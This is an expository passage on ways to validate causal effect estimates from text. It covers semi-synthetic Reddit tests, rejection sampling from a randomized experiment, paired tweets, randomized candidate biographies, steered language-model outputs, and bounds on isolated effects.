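Weld, West and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, asked whether Reddit users post less in a community after a moderator removes one of their posts. They used nine methods to adjust for the earlier posts of 13,786 users. All nine were about equally good at predicting which users had lost a post, but the estimated effects differed, and only some of the 95% intervals included zero. In another comparison, on how an author's gender affects a post's score, the methods that predicted gender best tended to give the smallest effects. Neither dataset could show which estimate was right.

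### Planting an effect in real texts

A *semi-synthetic test* combines real texts with simulated outcomes, so the experimenter knows the true effect. Weld and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. Take the comment histories of several thousand Reddit users and divide the users at random into two equal classes.
2. Add invented posts to the histories in class 1, for example one announcing a serious illness.
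3. Give the treatment to 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 2.
4. Draw the outcomes. In class 1, 90% of treated users and 10% of untreated users have a positive outcome. In class 2, 90% of users do, treated or not.

The true effect is 80 percentage points in class 1 and zero in class 2, for an average of 40. The class is the confounder, and the methods have to infer it from the posts. A positive outcome occurs for 90% of treated users and 82% of untreated users, so without adjustment the effect appears to be only 8 points.

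Weld and colleagues varied this design to make five tasks and ran 648 experiments on Reddit and Twitter data. Topic models did worst. When the clue was one planted post in a long history, adjusting for topics was no better than not adjusting, probably because a topic model summarises a history without regard to the treatment and loses rare details. A network based on BERT did best when the wording varied. Counts of words and phrases did better than the network when both classes had planted posts and only the number differed, or when there were fewer users to train on.

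In a further task, 95% of class 1 received the treatment instead of 90%. The methods predicted the treatment more accurately, but their estimates of the effect got worse because fewer users were comparable.

Weld and colleagues were most alarmed by their placebo test, in which eight of the nine methods reported a significant effect although the true average effect was zero. This is a bad result, but the name "placebo" is misleading because the treatment did have effects. It raised the outcome by 90 points in class 1 and lowered it by 90 in class 2, so a method had to weight the classes almost perfectly for the two to cancel. The test therefore doesn't show how often the same methods would find an effect for a word like "gan", which has no effect on anyone.

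An experimenter who invents the confounding assumes much of what is uncertain in a real study. Here the posts contain all the confounding, there are only two kinds of people, and a few stock phrases tell them apart. Passing the test shows that a method works when those assumptions hold. Results also depend on the form of the simulated outcome. In the masking simulations by Neubrander and colleagues, regression on the full text did well partly because the outcome was linear.

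We learn more when a method fails these tests than when it passes. Weld and colleagues argue that methods which struggle with two classes are very unlikely to do better in the more complicated real world. Their argument is mostly persuasive, but it depends on the kind of confounder. A topic model that misses one post about an illness might still identify a paper's subject well, because the subject affects the vocabulary of the whole abstract.

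### Thinning out a randomized experiment

In *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) start with a randomized experiment, in which a simple difference in averages estimates the effect without confounding. They then discard some cases so that the treatment becomes correlated with a confounder they choose. The texts and outcomes are real, and the researchers make up only the link between the confounder and the treatment.

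The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the effect from the full experiment.
2. Choose a confounder C that is related to the outcome. Without such a variable, discarding cases can't create confounding.
3. Decide how likely the treatment should be for each value of C in the new data. Call this P*(T | C).
4. Keep each case with probability P*(T = t | C = c) / (M × P(T = t)), where M is large enough that no probability exceeds 1.
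5. Hide C, give the methods only the texts, treatments and outcomes, and compare their estimates with the effect from step 1.

The formula in step 4 corrects a mistake in an earlier method, which drew a new treatment for each case from P* and kept the case only if the new treatment matched the real one. Suppose an experiment covers 200 papers in each of two fields and treats 30% of them, and we want 80% of field A and 20% of field B to be treated. On average, the two methods keep these papers:

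| | Field A: treated, untreated | Field B: treated, untreated | Field A's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | 60, 140 | 60, 140 | 50% |
| Earlier method | 48, 28 | 12, 112 | 38% |
| Rejection sampling | 60, 15 | 15, 60 | 50% |

The earlier method changes the mix of fields. If the treatment works better in one field than in the other, the average effect in the new data will differ from the experiment's, so even a perfect adjustment will seem wrong. Rejection sampling avoids this problem by keeping each field's share the same.

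In a simulation with 30% treated, adjusting for the true confounder gave an average error of 0.222 on data from the earlier method and 0.009 on data from rejection sampling. The 95% intervals contained the true effect in none of the 1,000 runs with the earlier method and in 97% of the runs with rejection sampling. When half the cases were treated, the two methods did equally well, because the earlier method then also keeps the same share of each group.

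Keith and colleagues applied their procedure to an experiment with about 70,000 observations on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. The site randomly swapped the order of two buttons on a paper's page. Putting the button for an "enhanced reader" first raised the share of users who clicked it by 11.3 percentage points. For the test, they used 4,379 observations of papers in physics or medicine, where the effect was 9.6 points, and made the field the confounder. They gave the methods only the words in each paper's title and abstract, which identify the field almost perfectly.

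The table gives the average error over 100 samples, as a percentage of the true effect:

| | Logistic regression | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 21% | 21% |
| Adjusting for the true field | 12% | 12% |
| Predicting the outcomes from the text | 146% | 24% |
| Weighting by treatment probability | 47% | 14% |
| Double machine learning | 191% | 13% |

With logistic regression, all three ways of adjusting for the text gave worse estimates than making no adjustment. Comparing how well the models predicted the treatment would not have revealed this, because logistic regression and decision trees did almost equally well on new data (average precision 0.59 and 0.60). Decision trees combined with an estimator that uses both predicted outcomes and weights gave the best result, which was about as good as adjusting for the true field.

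This test can identify bad methods, but it can't rank the good ones. Confounding changed the estimate by only about 2 points, and even adjusting for the true field left an error of 12%, because discarding cases leaves little data. In the smaller field, only 34 of the untouched observations ended in a click.

The treatment was also a button, so the text contained the confounder but not the treatment. This avoids the overlap problem that arises when the treatment is a word. Tierney and colleagues' test, built from humble and non-humble arguments, is closer to that case.

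### Two posts by one author

People sometimes reword a message for their own reasons and change little else. Twitter users, for example, often post the same link twice with different text. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, collected 1.77 million such pairs and compared how often other users retweeted each version. Both tweets in a pair have the same author and link, so neither the author's fame nor the general topic can explain why one was retweeted more.

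Timing could still explain the difference in retweets within a pair, since followers may ignore a link they have already seen. Tan and colleagues checked this with another 632,000 pairs in which the author had posted identical text twice. If only the wording matters, two identical tweets should do equally well. They nearly did when the author had more than 5,000 followers and posted both within 12 hours (the correlation between their retweet counts was 0.85), but not otherwise (0.31). Tan and colleagues used this negative control to decide which differently worded pairs to keep. They then removed the pairs with the most similar wording and kept those with the largest differences in retweets, which left 11,404.

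They also trained a classifier in the ordinary way, on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets from outside the pairs, and gave it the author's follower count and the time of posting. It told popular tweets from unpopular ones with 98.8% accuracy. But it picked the more successful tweet in a pair only 55.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A classifier trained on pairs reached 66.5%, and 65.6% on new pairs by other authors. People averaged 61.3% on a smaller sample.

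The fall from 98.8% to 55.9% exaggerates the confounding somewhat, because telling the most popular tweets from the least popular is an easier task. Still, the classifier trained on pairs did better with about half as many training examples. The two classifiers' word lists also differ:

| | Words that predict more retweets | Words that predict fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unpaired tweets | retweet, teen, fans, sale, bieber, houston | boss, foundation, roll, sales |
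| Trained on pairs | retweet, breaking, official, please, win | icymi, thanks, sorry, earlier, update |

Like "gan", the word "Bieber" indicates a popular topic, in this case on Twitter. Both lists include "retweet", and asking people to share a message may well get them to do it.

The pairs don't hold everything else constant. In one example, both tweets link to the same story about Paula Broadwell, but one is about her hope of returning to normal life and the other is about her photographs. Sharing a link doesn't control for which part of the story the author mentions. Authors also have reasons for posting again. "Icymi" ("in case you missed it") marks a tweet as a repeat, and Tan and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to share the earlier version. The tweet would still be a repeat without the word, so deleting it wouldn't remove that disadvantage. The check with identical tweets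 can't detect this kind of problem, because those authors hadn't rewritten anything.

An analyst could test a deconfounded lexicon on pairs like these by building it from ordinary tweets, controlling for author and topic, and then using it to pick the better tweet in each pair. If it were no more accurate than the uncontrolled classifier, the controls had probably not removed much of the confounding.

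### Giving texts to readers at random

When an experimenter assigns texts to readers at random, differences between readers don't systematically affect which texts they see. Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, took 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of candidates for the US Congress, removed the names, and randomly assigned the biographies to 1,886 participants. The participants gave 5,303 ratings of the candidates on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

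Fong and Grimmer used half the ratings to find ten features that helped to explain both the biographies' wording and the ratings, rather than choosing the features in advance. They used the other half to estimate the features' effects. Each feature is either present or absent, and a biography can have any number of them, which avoids the difficulty with topic proportions.

| Feature | Effect on rating | 95% interval |
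|---|---|---|
| Military service (words such as "combat", "medal") | +3.21 | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| Military service ("enlisted", "army") | +4.00 | 1.53 to 6.45 |
| Advanced degree | +2.43 | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| Previous political office | −2.26 | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| Legal training | −2.34 | −4.28 to −0.29 |

Readers' traits can explain these differences only by chance. But the veterans in the biographies may also differ from the other people described in age, home state or career. If readers are responding to one of those differences, the sufficiency assumption fails and researchers will wrongly attribute the effect to military service.

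The features also need names, and some are hard to name. One has "fraternity", "chapter" and "delta" among its top words, along with "air force" and "reserve", so an estimate of its effect would be hard to act on.

### Texts written by a model

Language models can supply experimental texts in any quantity. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) have a model write new texts or reproduce existing ones, show the texts to people, and estimate effects using the model's internal representation of each text. Wibisono and Wang describe this as the closest work to their own search for influential features, and list later extensions to images and to sequences of treatments.

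Because the model produced the text from the representation, the representation should contain whatever readers respond to, and nobody has to guess whether an embedding has captured the text. But the representation also contains the treatment, so adjusting for all of it would destroy overlap.

Feldman and colleagues try to control the writing itself. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something people can name, such as insults or Marxism. To *steer* the model, Feldman and colleagues strengthen one feature while the model writes.

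Steering one feature changes others. In one example, a speaker asks a city council to ban leaf blowers, and the model answers as a member of the council. Without steering, it supports the ban. When the "insults" feature is turned up a little, it politely argues against the ban, and when the feature is turned up further, it insults the speaker. If people rated the last answer as less civil, the cause could be the insult or the opposition to the ban.

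Adjusting for an embedding of the answers is the obvious correction, but the embeddings predict the treatment almost perfectly. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove information about the treatment from the embedding before adjusting for it. They do this in one of two ways:

- Residualize every dimension of the embedding, by predicting it from the treatment and subtracting the prediction.
- Drop the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. When steering works well, this direction contains much of the information about the treatment.

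They generated 607,500 texts with three language models and simulated outcomes with a true effect of 5. The table shows the average size of the bias:

| | Full embedding | Every dimension residualized | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Adjusting for the full embedding is clearly a bad idea, since it produced a bias nearly as large as the effect. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Because the treatment has only two values, residualizing a dimension subtracts one average from all the treated texts and another from all the untreated ones. If the insulting answers also oppose the ban more often, the subtraction removes that average difference along with the insults, and the analyst can no longer adjust for it. Neubrander and colleagues found the same problem with LEACE, which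 left the bias exactly as large as it was without adjustment.

The simulation could not reveal this problem, because Feldman and colleagues calculated the outcomes from the residualized embeddings. Residualizing makes the average embeddings of the treated and untreated texts nearly equal. When the simulated relationships are linear, almost no confounding is left to remove, so even a plain comparison of the two groups should give a result close to 5. No people rated the texts, so the experiment also doesn't show how well the remedy handles the side effects of steering on real readers.

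Feldman and colleagues prove a general upper limit of 2Lδ on the bias. Here δ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between treated and untreated texts with the same controls, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to such differences. An analyst can't calculate δ, because nobody has measured the rest of the text separately.

The table also leaves out features that responded poorly to steering. For those features, residualizing every dimension worked well with Gemma and Llama, but with Qwen the average bias was 379 when the true effect was 5. Dropping the first component gave an average bias of 0.8. Anyone using the method therefore needs to check first how well the steering worked.

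### Isolating one feature

Whether the change of position on leaf blowers counts as part of the effect depends on the question. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate two quantities. The *natural effect* of a feature includes whatever usually accompanies it, so the natural effect of humour in film scripts includes some of the effect of optimism. The *isolated effect* holds the rest of the text to the same distribution with and without the feature:

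isolated effect = E[Y(1, R) − Y(0, R)]

where R is the rest of the text. Someone choosing between whole scripts may want the natural effect, but someone deciding whether to add a joke needs the isolated one.

To estimate it, an analyst has to replace R with an approximation such as an embedding or a set of word categories. Lin and colleagues limit the damage from whatever the approximation leaves out:

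|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ² is the mean squared error in predicting the outcome, and ν² is the average squared weight when each text is weighted by the inverse of its treatment probability. A richer approximation usually lowers σ but raises ν, because it makes the treatment easier to predict. C_Y describes how much the omitted parts of the text would add to the prediction of the outcome, and C_D describes how much they would add to the weights. The analyst has to make assumptions about both, as in other sensitivity analyses.

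The *robustness value* is the size of the estimated effect divided by σν. It is how large C_Y × C_D must be before the true effect could be zero. For "rigorous" at the invented conference, adjusting for the subject gives an effect of 0.15, σ = 0.49 and ν = 2.5, so the robustness value is 0.15 / (0.49 × 2.5) = 0.12. If an encoding also partly reveals the word, so that the treatment probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, ν rises to 10 and the robustness value falls to 0.03, even if the estimate stays the same.

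Lin and colleagues tested the approach on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes that depended on ten categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category at a time, adjusting for two to nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, the estimates moved towards the true effect, with little loss of overlap.

Lin and colleagues' other test used a real outcome. Reddit users in weight-loss communities wrote about taking semaglutide or tirzepatide, and a language model had extracted from each post which drug the person took and whether they lost more than 5% of their weight. The researchers adjusted for the text of the posts in many ways, from word categories to large embeddings, and compared their estimates with the result of a clinical trial. Every 95% interval contained both the trial's result and zero.

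Most of the estimates had the right sign, but an analyst without the trial could not have ruled out that the drugs work equally well. The data were also too noisy to show which way of representing the posts was best. A high robustness value doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it concerns what the approximation omits, not random error. The trial is also an imperfect benchmark, since its patients took fixed doses and the Reddit users chose whether to post about their results.

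### Which assumption each check could refute

An analyst with a word list can run several of these checks, but a bad result counts against a different assumption in each case:

| Check | Bad result | Assumption it could refute | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in I(L) | The words don't improve predictions on new texts | The words add information beyond the measured confounders | Whether a hidden confounder supplies that information |
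| Association with the confounder | The list predicts the subject as well as it did before | The method removed words that only reveal the subject | Whether it also removed words with real effects |
| Inspection of the word list | Names of companies, people or techniques remain | The measured confounders are the only ones, and the method controlled for them | Whether plausible words such as "unconvincing" have any effect |
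| Semi-synthetic test, or a thinned-out experiment | The estimate misses the known effect | The method works when the text contains the confounders | Whether the real text contains them |
| Natural experiment | The words don't predict which of two matched texts does better | The original analysis removed confounding by whatever the pairs hold fixed, such as author and topic | Whether other differences within the pairs explain the result |
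| Randomized text | Adding or removing the word doesn't change the average outcome | The word has an average effect on these readers | Whether the edit changed something else, and whether other readers would respond in the same way |
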